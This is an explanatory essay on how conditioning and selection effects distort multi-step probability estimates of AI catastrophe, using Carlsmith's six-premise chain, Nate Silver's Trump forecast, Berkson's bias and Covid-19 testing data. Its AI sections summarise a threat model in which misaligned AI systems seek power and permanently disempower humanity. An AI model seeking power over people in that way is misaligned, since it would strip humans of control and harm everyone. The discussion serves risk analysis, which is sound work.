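# Selection effects in step-by-step estimates of AI risk

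## Probability chains and what it means to assume an earlier step

A probability chain is a way of estimating how likely a complicated outcome is. The forecaster lists the steps that would lead to the outcome, estimates the probability of the first step and of each later step assuming all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities. People who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) often use this method because no such catastrophe has happened, so they have no past frequency to use. Listing the steps also lets two people who disagree find the step they disagree about.

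Most of the difficulty comes from assuming that an earlier step has happened, because this leaves only the futures in which it did, and those may be unusual. If the first step is that somebody builds very powerful AI within a few decades, the remaining futures are ones where progress was fast, and perhaps where companies were racing each other and no government stopped them. Later steps may be much more or less likely in those futures than across all futures. This is a selection effect, a change in probabilities or correlations that comes from looking only at cases that passed some filter.

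### The chain rule

For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B)

where the upright bar means "given". P(B|A) is the probability that A and B both happen, divided by the probability that A happens.

We can picture 100 equally likely worlds, each of which is one complete way things could go. If A happens in 60 of them, conditioning on A means discarding the other 40. If B happens in 30 of the remaining 60, P(B|A) is 50%. Conditioning on B as well leaves only those 30, and if C happens in 12 of them, P(C|A,B) is 40%. The probability of all three steps is then 60/100 × 30/60 × 12/30. The 60s and 30s cancel, leaving 12/100, which is the share of worlds in which all three happen.

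This cancelling proves the rule regardless of why the steps go together, so A need not cause B. But each number must be a share of the worlds where all the earlier steps happened. Suppose C also happens in 8 of the discarded worlds, so that it happens in 20 of the original 100. A forecaster who used this overall 20% for the last factor, instead of 40%, would get 6% when the true answer is 12%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

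*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains one of the best-known probability chains about AI. Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to estimate how likely it is that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070 and be left permanently powerless.

Carlsmith worried about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And their models of the world are accurate enough to include the consequences of gaining power over humans. He called them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He feared that such a system might have the wrong objectives and seek power because power is useful for almost any objective. In a March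 2022 talk, he explained this kind of failure, which he called misalignment, by comparing two employees. One gives a bad presentation because they lack competence, while the other competently does the wrong thing by stealing your money in some clever way.

These are his six premises, with the probability he gave each one assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last column shows how many of 1,000 worlds remain after applying each probability in turn.

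| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Worlds left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 650 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 520 |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 208 |
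| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 135 |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 54 |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 51 |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith gave as about 5%.

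Of the 135 worlds where the earlier premises hold and misaligned systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, Carlsmith estimated that AI would go on to disempower humanity in 40%. This figure for premise 5 is easily misread as his overall probability that AI will disempower humanity. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, treats Carlsmith's as a leading formulation of the argument but restates the premises without their conditions. The conditions can be left out when assessing whether each premise is true, but they are needed when multiplying the probabilities, unless the premises are independent of one another.

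Carlsmith's appendix shows how an assumption can change a probability. When he shortened the chain there to three premises by leaving out the one about incentives, his probability for the alignment premise (number 3 in the table) fell from 40% to 35%. He had not changed his mind about alignment, but the 35% covers every world where APS systems are feasible, including those where nobody has much reason to build them. He expected that in those worlds a flawed system would less often look attractive enough to deploy. If strong incentives exist in 80% of the feasible worlds, and the alignment premise holds in 40% of those, then it holds in about 15% of the rest, because 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35. All of his figures are round, so the 15% is imprecise, but it is well below 40%.

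He asked readers to treat the whole exercise as tentative. Low-end values for the premises gave an overall probability of about 1%, and high-end values gave about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also regarded the product as a lower bound on the probability of this kind of catastrophe, since it could happen even if some of the six premises were false. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that doesn't meet the APS definition might still seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

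In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report that put his total above 10%. He gave no new probabilities for the individual premises, so it is unclear which ones had changed. In November 2025, before starting a job at the AI company Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology such companies are building has a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" of destroying humanity's entire future. That figure has no deadline and is not derived from the six premises, so it is not an update of the 2070 estimate, though it hardly suggests that he has returned to 5%.

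### Why two steps go together

Two steps are correlated when learning about one changes the probability of the other. Sometimes this is because one causes the other. Rain makes pavements wet, so someone who hears that it rained last night can expect a wet pavement.

In other cases a third thing causes both. *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's statistics textbook (2016), gives the example of ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise together because hot weather increases both. It also discusses a University of Winnipeg study in which teenagers who texted a lot tended to be shallow. News outlets took this as proof that texting makes teenagers shallow, but the correlation could also arise because shallow teenagers are more drawn to texting, or because some common factor, perhaps a gene, produces both.

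The two things may also be related only because of how the cases were filtered. Suppose that among a city's newly opened restaurants, the quality of the cooking is unrelated to the location. Good cooking and a good location each help a restaurant survive, and restaurants with neither tend to close. Ten years later, the surviving restaurants on quiet back streets will have better cooks on average than those on the main square, because restaurants on back streets usually needed good cooking to survive. Being on a back street did not improve anyone's cooking, and a diner who had visited every restaurant in its opening week would have found no such pattern.

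Any of these could link the steps of Carlsmith's chain. Strong incentives might directly push a developer to release a system it has doubts about. Fierce competition might cause both the strong incentives and a weak response once the damage begins. Filtering could matter because a trillion dollars of damage could result from exceptionally hard alignment or from exceptional carelessness by the people deploying the systems. Among the worlds that reach that much damage, evidence that the developers were careful is some reason to think that alignment was hard, even if care and difficulty were unrelated before the filtering.

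### Learning that a step happened, and making it happen

*Causal Bayes Nets and the Do-Operator*, a teaching text, describes a doctor who tells a patient that people with yellow teeth have a higher rate of lung cancer. The patient asks whether painting the teeth white would lower the risk. It would not, because smoking both stains teeth and causes cancer. The statistic is still sound, and an insurer could use it.

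Pearl, Glymour and Jewell distinguish conditioning on an event A from intervening to bring it about. Conditioning narrows attention to the cases where A happens, without changing anything. Intervening fixes A from outside, which changes the system and cuts A off from whatever would normally have determined it. P(B|A) is the probability of B in the worlds where A comes about in the ordinary way. They write the probability that B would have if somebody brought A about as P(B|do(A)). For example, if the police shut every ice cream shop in town, sales drop to nothing but crime stays the same, because low sales are no longer a sign of cool weather.

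The two probabilities can even point in opposite directions. The same authors work through an example with 700 patients, half of whom took a drug. These are the shares who recovered:

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 93% of 87 | 87% of 270 |
| Women | 73% of 263 | 69% of 80 |
| All patients | 78% of 350 | 83% of 350 |

Both men and women recovered more often with the drug than without it. Yet patients who took it recovered less often overall, because most of them were women, and women recovered less often than men with or without the drug. If all you know about a patient is that they took the drug, 78% is the right probability of recovery. To find the drug's effect, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell keep the separate recovery rates for men and women but weight them by the numbers of men and women among all 700 patients. This gives a recovery rate of 83.2% if everybody takes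 the drug and 78.2% if nobody does. The drug therefore raises the recovery rate by five percentage points, even though learning that a patient took it lowers the probability that they recovered.

In symbols, with z standing for the background type (here, man or woman) and Σ for a sum over the types, the two quantities are

P(B|A) = Σ P(B|A,z) × P(z|A)

P(B|do(A)) = Σ P(B|A,z) × P(z)

Conditioning and intervention differ only in how they weight the types. Conditioning uses the mix of types among the cases where A happened, and intervention uses the mix in the whole population. When a coin toss decides who gets the drug, the mix is the same in both groups apart from chance, so the two probabilities coincide. In a forecast about AI, z might separate worlds where developers race from worlds where they cooperate.

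The formula for intervention requires background types that capture the common causes of A and B and that A itself doesn't change. Sorting the patients by their blood pressure after treatment, for instance, would give the wrong answer if the drug works partly by changing blood pressure. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell also assume that intervening has no side effects. For example, a patient who has to take a drug against their religious beliefs may not recover as a willing patient would.

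### Which probability a chain needs

The drug example shows why a chain needs P(B|A). Half of the 700 patients took the drug, and 78% of that half recovered, so 39% of all patients both took the drug and recovered. This matches the head count of about 273 patients. Using the causal figure of 83.2% instead would give 41.6%, which is about 18 recovered patients too many.

A chain's later probabilities can therefore describe unusual worlds without making the chain invalid. If racing developers are more common in worlds where somebody builds APS systems than in worlds at large, the probability for the next step should reflect that, because the multiplication is valid when each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened.

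The numbers can still be wrong. Carlsmith warned that people may find it hard to imagine truly updating on the earlier premises, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. This mistake is called under-updating. A forecaster can also get every number right but misread one as the effect of a policy.

The probability given for the alignment premise is 40% with strong incentives and an implied 15% without them. This doesn't mean a government could bring the 40% down to 15% by taxing APS systems so heavily that nobody had a strong incentive to build them. Some of that gap may well be a real effect, since people are less tempted to deploy a flawed system that earns little. But when Carlsmith allowed for a world without strong incentives, he mainly had in mind one where planning and strategic awareness turn out not to be much use for the tasks people want done. A tax would leave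 the technology as useful as before and its objectives as hard to control.

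## How passing earlier steps changes which worlds remain

A later step can become much more likely once earlier steps have happened, even if those steps did nothing to cause it, because the remaining worlds may be a different mix from the original one. This change in the mix is called reweighting.

### Two types of world

Suppose a project has to pass six stages, and the world is one of two equally likely types. The project passes each stage with probability 0.9 in a favourable world and 0.1 in an unfavourable one. Within each type the stages are independent, so passing one does not change the chance of passing the next.

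Across all worlds, each stage has a 50% chance of success, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A forecaster who multiplies six of these chances gets 1.6%. But the project succeeds in 53% of favourable worlds (0.9 to the sixth power) and in one in a million unfavourable ones. Averaging the two gives an overall chance of success of 26.6%, which is 17 times the forecaster's estimate.

This is what happens to 10,000 such worlds:

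| Stages passed | Favourable worlds left | Unfavourable worlds left | Favourable share | Chance of passing the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 82% |
| 2 | 4,050 | 50 | 98.8% | 89% |
| 3 | 3,645 | 5 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 4 | 3,281 | fewer than 1 | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 5 | 2,952 | fewer than 1 | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 6 | 2,657 | fewer than 1 | over 99.9% | |

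The favourable share comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. After one stage it gives

P(favourable | passed) = P(passed | favourable) × P(favourable) / P(passed) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9

The chance of passing the second stage is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

With several stages, it is quicker to use odds. The odds that the world is favourable start at 1 to 1. A favourable world is nine times as likely to pass a stage as an unfavourable one, so each pass multiplies the odds by nine. After four passes they are 6,561 to 1, so the chance of passing the next stage is almost exactly 90%. Multiplying the last column gives 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90, which is 26.6% again. The forecaster who got 1.6% used the right formula and the right number for the first stage, but the wrong numbers for the other five.

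How far the later numbers should rise depends on how different the types are. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, each stage would still have a 50% chance overall, but the true chance of passing every stage would be only 2.5%. After four passes, the chance of passing the fifth stage would be 57%. If all worlds were alike, with a 50% chance at every stage, the correct figure for passing every stage would be 1.6%. So to decide how far to update, a forecaster has to judge how much worlds differ in ways that affect several stages at once, as well as the overall chance at each stage.

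Reweighting can also lower later probabilities. A politician might win a party's nomination by appealing to its most committed members, and for that reason do badly in the general election. Suppose half of candidates are like this, with a 90% chance of winning the nomination and, if nominated, a 10% chance of winning the general election, while the other half have these chances reversed. The chance that a candidate wins both is 9%, but the naive product, which multiplies the 50% average for each contest, is 25%. The naive product is too low when the same worlds favour every step, and can be too high when different worlds favour different steps.

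A step that nearly always happens can't cause much reweighting, because assuming it happens rules out few worlds. If an early step happens in 95% of worlds, the probability of a later step can rise from 20% overall to at most about 21% (20/95). An early step that happens in only half of worlds could raise it to 40%. Conditional probabilities therefore need the most thought when they follow a surprising step.

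### Trump's six stages of doom

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", about Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. The stages were the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one, and so about a 2% chance of the nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, has become the usual account of what went wrong with this estimate.

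By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. A 50% chance of passing each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance overall, but according to Arbital, his chance on prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, was 75%.

That market figure holds for most of March, but Trump's odds then fell. PredictWise, which estimates probabilities from several such markets, had him in the 70s until about the end of the month, HuffPost reported. On PredictIt, a single market, his chances fell from 67% to 44% in the week to 1 April, according to Athavaley (2016), in *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops*. Betfair bettors had him at about 70% after he won Arizona and at 56% on 1 April, according to figures from Silver quoted by Political Wire (2016). These estimates vary, but even the lowest is well above 25%.

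The 25% is better evidence of a mistake than Trump's victory is. Things with a 2% chance happen one time in 50, so his victory does not prove that 2% was too low, and Arbital concedes that Silver may have been right to start with a low number. But Silver's stages implied a 25% chance for a candidate who had already passed four of them. In the two-type example, that candidate would have an 81% chance of passing both remaining stages.

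Still, the gap between 25% and 75% is not a clean measure of under-updating, because by March the bettors knew more than that Trump had passed four stages. They also knew which rivals had dropped out, how many delegates he had and what the polls showed. To isolate the mistake, someone would have had to ask Silver in August 2015 what chance he would give Trump if he learned only that Trump would survive until March, and there is no published record of anyone asking him that.

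Silver did revise his view before then. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) puts Silver's estimate in early January at 12% or 13%. Iowa had not yet voted, so Trump had passed two stages at most, and four more at 50% each would have given about 6%. Silver's estimate was about twice that, which suggests that the 50% figures were not careful estimates of what he would believe at each stage.

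Silver said much the same afterwards. According to Morris, he explained that the early percentages were "subjective odds" and did not come from a statistical model, partly because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and the data are patchy. In the post-mortem quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he wrote "We didn't just get unlucky" and called his early forecasts overconfident. But he also warned that a single event is a poor test of a probabilistic forecast, and that hindsight could lead people to overrate the next candidate like Trump.

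Silver suggested that a better starting estimate would have been 10% to 12%. A reader of Sam Wang's rival site, the Princeton Election Consortium, explained how to derive those figures. Silver had counted six to eight earlier candidates who resembled Trump, all of whom lost. If every success rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely beforehand, then after n failures in a row the estimated chance for the next candidate is 1/(n + 2), which is 12.5% for six failures and 10% for eight. This correction doesn't depend on conditioning on earlier stages, so some of the error in his 2% estimate may have come from relying too heavily on a few cases.

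In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016) was unimpressed by the new figure and doubted that Silver would have revised his estimate if Trump had lost. In an earlier 2016 post, *Did data journalism lose*, he attributed FiveThirtyEight's slow retreat from the six stages to motivated reasoning, since its writers plainly disliked Trump. If he is right, a forecaster who didn't care who won might not fail in the same way.

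### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, has made Silver's forecast the standard example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In this fallacy, someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. He objects that this can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that later happen. Arbital's explanation of the fallacy covers several errors, only some of which involve reweighting.

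One mistake is to use a stage's overall probability where the chain needs its probability given the earlier stages. Silver obviously knew the difference, but Arbital guesses that he still pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, instead of a Trump who had already won repeatedly. Carlsmith warned about this kind of under-updating. Arbital adds that people update much further when they watch something surprising happen than when they only suppose it.

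Another complaint is that some stages are optional. A candidate who wins a majority of delegates before the convention faces no fight there, so the sixth stage is close to automatic for someone who has passed the fifth. Trump did win a majority, and there was no convention fight. A candidate who falls short of a majority may still win on a later ballot, so the fifth stage is not strictly necessary.

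The betting at Betfair on 1 April shows how much this second route can matter. Bettors put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 56% and the chance of the convention needing more than one ballot at 63%. Even if Trump won every time the convention was settled on the first ballot (37%), he would have to win at least 30% of the conventions with several ballots to make up the other 19 points (19/63). Silver thought this was far too generous to Trump and said the market made little sense. The disagreement was over how likely an alternative route was, and better conditioning on the listed stages would not have settled it.

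Yudkowsky's remaining complaint is that people prefer middling probabilities. If ten independent steps each have a 98% chance, the product is 82%, but someone uncomfortable going above 90% for any step will get at most 35%. This error can occur without a common cause or selection. Adding more steps makes it worse, and a motivated sceptic can always find more to add.

This reluctance makes under-updating harder to fix. In the two-type example, the correct probability is about 90% from the third stage onwards, and a forecaster who has read about overconfidence may hesitate to write that down four times in a row. Arbital makes the same point about Trump in late March. The markets' 75% corresponds to roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance at the convention after that. The 90% would have sounded reckless without a market price to cite.

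Yudkowsky concludes that people should abandon the method, which he calls "a doomed methodology" because even Silver could not make it work.

### Replies to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky singled out a blog post by Jeff Kaufman as the most egregious example. It was about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding each one. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he agreed that people can mislead themselves this way into thinking something is much less likely than it is. But he denied that he had done so, and thought that working in stages was probably a good approach in general.

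A note to his original post, *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, supports him on the first error. He knew that the collapse of society and the failure of his cryonics organisation were far from independent, so his figure for the organisation's failure assumed that society had survived. His other figures also assumed that nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. His answer on optional stages is that he thought every item on the list had to go right.

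The note does not show that Kaufman updated far enough, because a forecaster can label a number "conditional" and still give the same number they would have given without the condition. The risk of updating too little varies from item to item. If he thinks society will probably survive, assuming that it does rules out few worlds and should barely change his other estimates. The risk is greater after an item he expected to go wrong, because assuming it went well rules out more worlds.

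Others on LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky's ideas have many followers, have objected that people use the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to dismiss any product of conditional probabilities, even though the chain rule is true. The objection is correct, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's best point, which is that a forecaster who puts 50% in every row of the table above has chosen the wrong probabilities, even if they multiply them correctly.

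Giving up on stages seems an overreaction to that mistake. Someone who estimates the whole outcome directly still needs a view on how its parts depend on each other, but can leave it unstated. Silver stated his numbers, so a reader could work out the 25% and ask whether anyone would believe it about a candidate who had won for two months. Readers can check Carlsmith's chain the same way. Its last three premises imply a 25% chance of existential catastrophe once the first three are true (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). If that seems too low or too high for a world in which people have strong reasons to build APS systems and great trouble making them safe, one of the three later numbers needs another look.

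### When forecasters disagree about every stage

Several reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for his premises. In June 2023, a LessWrong post, *Multiple stages of fallacy*, used these figures to look for signs that forecasters underestimate how strongly the stages are correlated. It converted each probability to a logit, the logarithm of the odds, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%, and then calculated the correlation between every pair of stages. For most pairs, reviewers who gave a higher probability for one stage also tended to give a higher one for the other.

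The author gave the statistical test almost no weight because the correlations between pairs of stages are not independent. The author also left out one anonymous reviewer and filled in missing data on five of the six stages for another reviewer, Nate Soares, whose disagreement with Carlsmith comes up later.

A bigger problem is that correlation across forecasters is different from dependence between premises. If one reviewer, Ana, gives each of two premises 80% and another, Ben, gives each 20%, their answers are perfectly correlated. But both may believe the premises are independent, so that learning the first is true would not change their minds about the second. Ana may be gloomier than Ben, or read the definitions more loosely. Conversely, ten reviewers could give identical numbers, with no correlation between their answers, while each thinks the second premise is nearly certain if the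 first is true and nearly impossible if it is false.

The correlation does matter to a reader who doesn't know whom to believe. Suppose this reader trusts Ana and Ben equally. Averaging their figures for each premise gives 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. But multiplying each person's figures first gives 64% for Ana and 4% for Ben, which average to 34%. For this reader, "Ana is right" and "Ben is right" work like two types of world. If the first premise turns out to be true, Bayes' rule raises the probability that Ana is right from 50% to 80%, and the probability of the second premise from 50% to 68%. So the premises depend on each other for the reader, although they don't for Ana or Ben.

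The post's main argument is a version of this. People usually estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe because somebody else thinks it likely. If you thought the first three steps improbable and they happen, the people who expected them have predicted better than you, and you should trust them more about the fourth, even if you cannot see how they reached their view. The post gives the analogy of a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. On Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, although none of the earlier bets involved Boeing.

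According to the post, this is difficult because a forecaster who imagines being wrong three times doesn't learn why. They can defer to a rival whose predictions came true, but it is much harder to start thinking as the rival does. General beliefs also carry over from one step to the next. Someone who believes that society rarely resists strong incentives will tend to give high figures both for the incentive to build powerful AI and for its unsafe deployment. Someone who doubts this will still doubt it at the deployment step, even after assuming that the incentives were strong.

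The post also cites a theorem about logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise those probabilities over time. If a simple process keeps producing statements and the reasoner assumes that all of them so far are correct, the reasoner's confidence in the next one approaches certainty. But the theorem describes the limit of a very long sequence, and a step-by-step estimate of AI risk has perhaps six steps.

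In a six-step estimate, how much trust a rival earns by the later steps depends on how far apart your forecasts were on the earlier ones. If you gave each of four steps 80% and your rival gave each 90%, four successes multiply the odds in the rival's favour by (0.9/0.8)⁴, or about 1.6. If you gave each step 10% and they gave each 90%, the odds go up by a factor of 6,561. This trust extends to the later steps only if the rival's success came from something that bears on them. A person who correctly predicted fast progress in AI because they understood computer chips has not shown any insight into whether governments will respond to a disaster.

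### Frailty and schooling

Researchers can observe reweighting in groups of people, though not across possible worlds, because nobody can rerun the next 50 years of AI development. In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) worked through what happens when people in a population have different risks of death. In their simplest case, 80% of a cohort are frail and die at a rate of 6% a year, and the rest are robust and die at a rate of 1%. Each person's risk stays constant, but the frail die sooner, so robust people make up a growing share of the survivors. On these figures, the cohort's death rate falls from 5% at the start to about 4% after 20 years, 2.8% after 40 and 1.4% after 75.

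Their formula is the one behind the table of worlds above. If π(x) is the share of survivors at age x who are frail, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the death rates of the frail and the robust, then the observed death rate is

π(x) × μ₁ + (1 − π(x)) × μ₂

The two death rates stay fixed, and all of the change comes from π(x).

Vaupel and Yashin apply this to people leaving prison. The longer former prisoners have been out, the less likely they are to reoffend in the next year. This rate would fall even if each person's risk stayed constant, as long as some had reformed and others were incorrigible, because the incorrigible ones would soon be back in prison. A prison service therefore can't tell from the falling rate whether supervising a particular person for longer would reduce their risk.

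Selection can also hide a change. Vaupel and Yashin point out in *The Deviant Dynamics* that individuals' death rates rise faster with age than their cohort's observed rate, because the cohort keeps losing its frailest members.

Selection can mislead even researchers running a randomised trial. Suppose a treatment helps only the frail, and lowers their death rate by the same amount at every age. At the start of the trial, the treated group will have a clearly lower death rate than the untreated group. As the frail die, both groups come to consist mostly of robust people, whom the treatment doesn't help, and the difference in death rates disappears. A researcher might conclude that the treatment wears off.

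Studies of schooling face the same problem. In many societies, family background strongly influences whether children get through the early stages of education, but has less influence on whether they continue at the later stages. One explanation is that older students depend less on their parents. Another is that the students who reach the later stages are a selected group, and this selection alone can weaken the link between family background and continuing.

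An invented example shows how. Suppose half of the children in both rich and poor families are strong students. At every stage of school, strong students continue 95% of the time if they are rich and 90% if they are poor. For weak students the figures are 85% and 50%, because money pays for help that strong students hardly need. These are the shares of the remaining students who continue at each stage:

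| Stage | Rich | Poor | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| 2 | 90% | 76% | 15 |
| 3 | 91% | 81% | 10 |
| 4 | 91% | 84% | 7 |

Money matters exactly as much for each kind of student at stage 4 as at stage 1. The gap between rich and poor students shrinks because most of the weak poor students have left. By stage 4, about 85% of the remaining poor students are strong, compared with 58% of the rich ones.

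Cameron and Heckman (1998), in *Life Cycle Schooling and Dynamic Selection Bias*, examined the statistical model that researchers had used to conclude that family influence weakens as students progress. They found that the usual interpretation treats families as short-sighted, choosing one stage at a time, and depends on arbitrary assumptions about how unobserved differences between students are distributed. They fitted the same data with a different model that had fewer parameters and did not need those assumptions. Because selection could account for some of the decline in family influence, we cannot tell from the pattern alone whether parents matter less at 18 than at 8.

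A forecaster of AI risk would make the equivalent mistake by seeing that a background factor, such as how fiercely developers compete, makes little difference to the later steps of a chain and concluding that it hardly matters. If competition strongly affects the early steps, most of the worlds that reach the later ones will be competitive, and the few that aren't will have got there for some other reason, perhaps because the technology was unusually easy to build or unusually profitable.

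Vaupel and Yashin add that the members of a population may sometimes be too similar for selection to matter much. They advise looking for a mismatch between what is known about individuals and what is observed in the population. For example, if other evidence indicates that each person's risk of death keeps rising exponentially with age, but the observed death rate levels off among the very old, the survivors are probably unusually robust. Forecasters of AI risk can observe only one world, so they have to estimate from argument alone how different the possible worlds are.

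## How conditioning links causes that were independent

Assuming that a step happened can also link two of its causes that are otherwise independent. An event with two or more causes is a joint effect, which statisticians also call a collider because the arrows from its causes meet there in a causal diagram. In the first section's restaurant example, survival was a joint effect of good cooking and a good location.

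### Berkson's hospital patients

Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, warned that two diseases can be correlated among hospital patients even if they are unrelated in the population. This can happen when both diseases make people more likely to go into hospital.

Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, adapt one of his examples. In a population of 10 million, 3% of people have cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, whether or not they have diabetes. The hospital sample contains 0.5% of the people with neither disease, 3% of those with only cholecystitis, 5.5% of those with only diabetes, and 10.2% of those with both. About 5% of the diabetic patients in the sample therefore have cholecystitis, compared with about 16% of the other patients. The rate is higher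 among the others because they must have had some reason besides diabetes to go into hospital, and for some of them it was cholecystitis. A doctor who saw only these patients might wrongly conclude that diabetes protects the gallbladder.

Pearl calls this kind of reasoning "explaining away". Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a party with 100 guests. Half of them eat tainted sandwiches, and 10% of each half already have flu, so what a guest ate is unrelated to whether they have flu. If the sandwiches and the flu each always cause a fever, and nothing else does, 55 guests develop one. Ten of those 55, or 18%, have flu. If you learn that a feverish guest ate the sandwiches, the probability of flu falls to 10%, the same as for any guest, because the sandwiches are enough to explain the fever. If you learn that the guest didn't eat them, the probability rises to 100%.

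Other possible causes of fever weaken the effect. Suppose 20% of the guests who avoided the sandwiches and don't have flu get a fever from something else. A feverish guest who avoided the sandwiches then has a 36% chance of having flu, instead of 100%.

### One structure behind many biases

Epidemiologists have separate names for the biases that arise when people volunteer for a study, drop out of it, refuse to answer questions or become too ill to work. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins argued in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (2004) that these biases have the same structure. In each, the researcher conditions on something affected by both the suspected cause (or something that influences it) and the outcome (or something that influences it).

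The outcome therefore doesn't have to affect who ends up in the sample. One of their examples is a study of whether a drug prevents AIDS in people with HIV. Some patients leave because the drug gives them side effects, and others leave because their weak immune systems have made them too ill to attend. Suppose the drug does nothing to prevent AIDS. The patients who stay despite side effects will tend to have stronger immune systems, since they probably didn't have the other reason to leave. They will therefore develop AIDS less often, and the drug will appear to work. Assigning the drug at random does not prevent this, because patients drop out afterwards.

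Conditioning on a consequence of a shared effect can also make its independent causes correlated. Hernán and colleagues imagine a gene and a smoking habit that are unrelated but both cause heart disease. If doctors prescribe a medicine after diagnosing heart disease, the gene and smoking will be correlated among people who take it.

### Who had a Covid-19 test

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, much of the data came from people who had gone into hospital, had a test or volunteered for a study. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) examined how people who had been tested differed from the other participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. UK Biobank had 486,967 participants, of whom 1,410 had data on Covid-19 tests. Having had a test was associated with 811 of the 2,556 characteristics examined (32%), including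 frailty, medication, air pollution, socio-economic status and genetic ancestry.

Any of those 811 characteristics could therefore seem related to Covid-19 among the tested participants without influencing who caught it. The count doesn't show how large such false correlations were, because nobody knew which untested participants had caught the virus.

The results for ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, show how much the sample can matter. Among users of a British symptom-tracking app, people who took these drugs were twice as likely to report Covid-19 based on their symptoms, even after researchers adjusted for age, sex, weight, diabetes and heart disease. An earlier, smaller batch of data from the app had given an odds ratio above four. Among users who had been tested, the drugs looked slightly protective, though there was no good evidence of any association. Griffith and colleagues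 thought the simplest explanation was that each set of users had been selected in a different way.

They also describe how testing rules could make working in healthcare look safe. In their simplified picture of the UK before late April 2020, only frontline health workers and people who needed hospital care got tests. Suppose 20% of infected health workers become severely ill, compared with 10% of other infected people. If every health worker gets a test but other people get one only when severely ill, 20% of the infected health workers in the data will have severe illness, and so will 100% of the other infected people. According to *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, early studies did make healthcare work look protective in this way.

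Selection does not always cause a large bias. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* compares the link between smoking and having a rectal examination in a full dataset and among only those participants who agreed to let researchers link their health records. The odds ratio was 0.69 in the full data and 0.76 in the selected group, so a researcher with data on only the selected group would have reached much the same conclusion.

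### Easy technology and racing developers

The causes of a step in a forecast about AI can become linked in the same way. Suppose powerful AI is equally likely to be technically easy or hard to build, and developers are equally likely to race each other or not. The two are independent. Developers succeed in building the AI with probability 0.9 if it is easy and they race, 0.5 if only one of these is true, and 0.1 if neither is. Here is what happens in 1,000 worlds:

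| Type of world | Number of worlds | Chance of success | Worlds where developers succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, racing | 250 | 90% | 225 |
| Easy, no racing | 250 | 50% | 125 |
| Hard, racing | 250 | 50% | 125 |
| Hard, no racing | 250 | 10% | 25 |

Developers succeed in 500 worlds and race in 350 of those, so reweighting has raised the share of worlds with racing from 50% to 70%. Racing is also no longer equally common in easy and hard worlds. Among the worlds where developers succeed, they race in 225 of the 350 easy ones (64%) and 125 of the 150 hard ones (83%).

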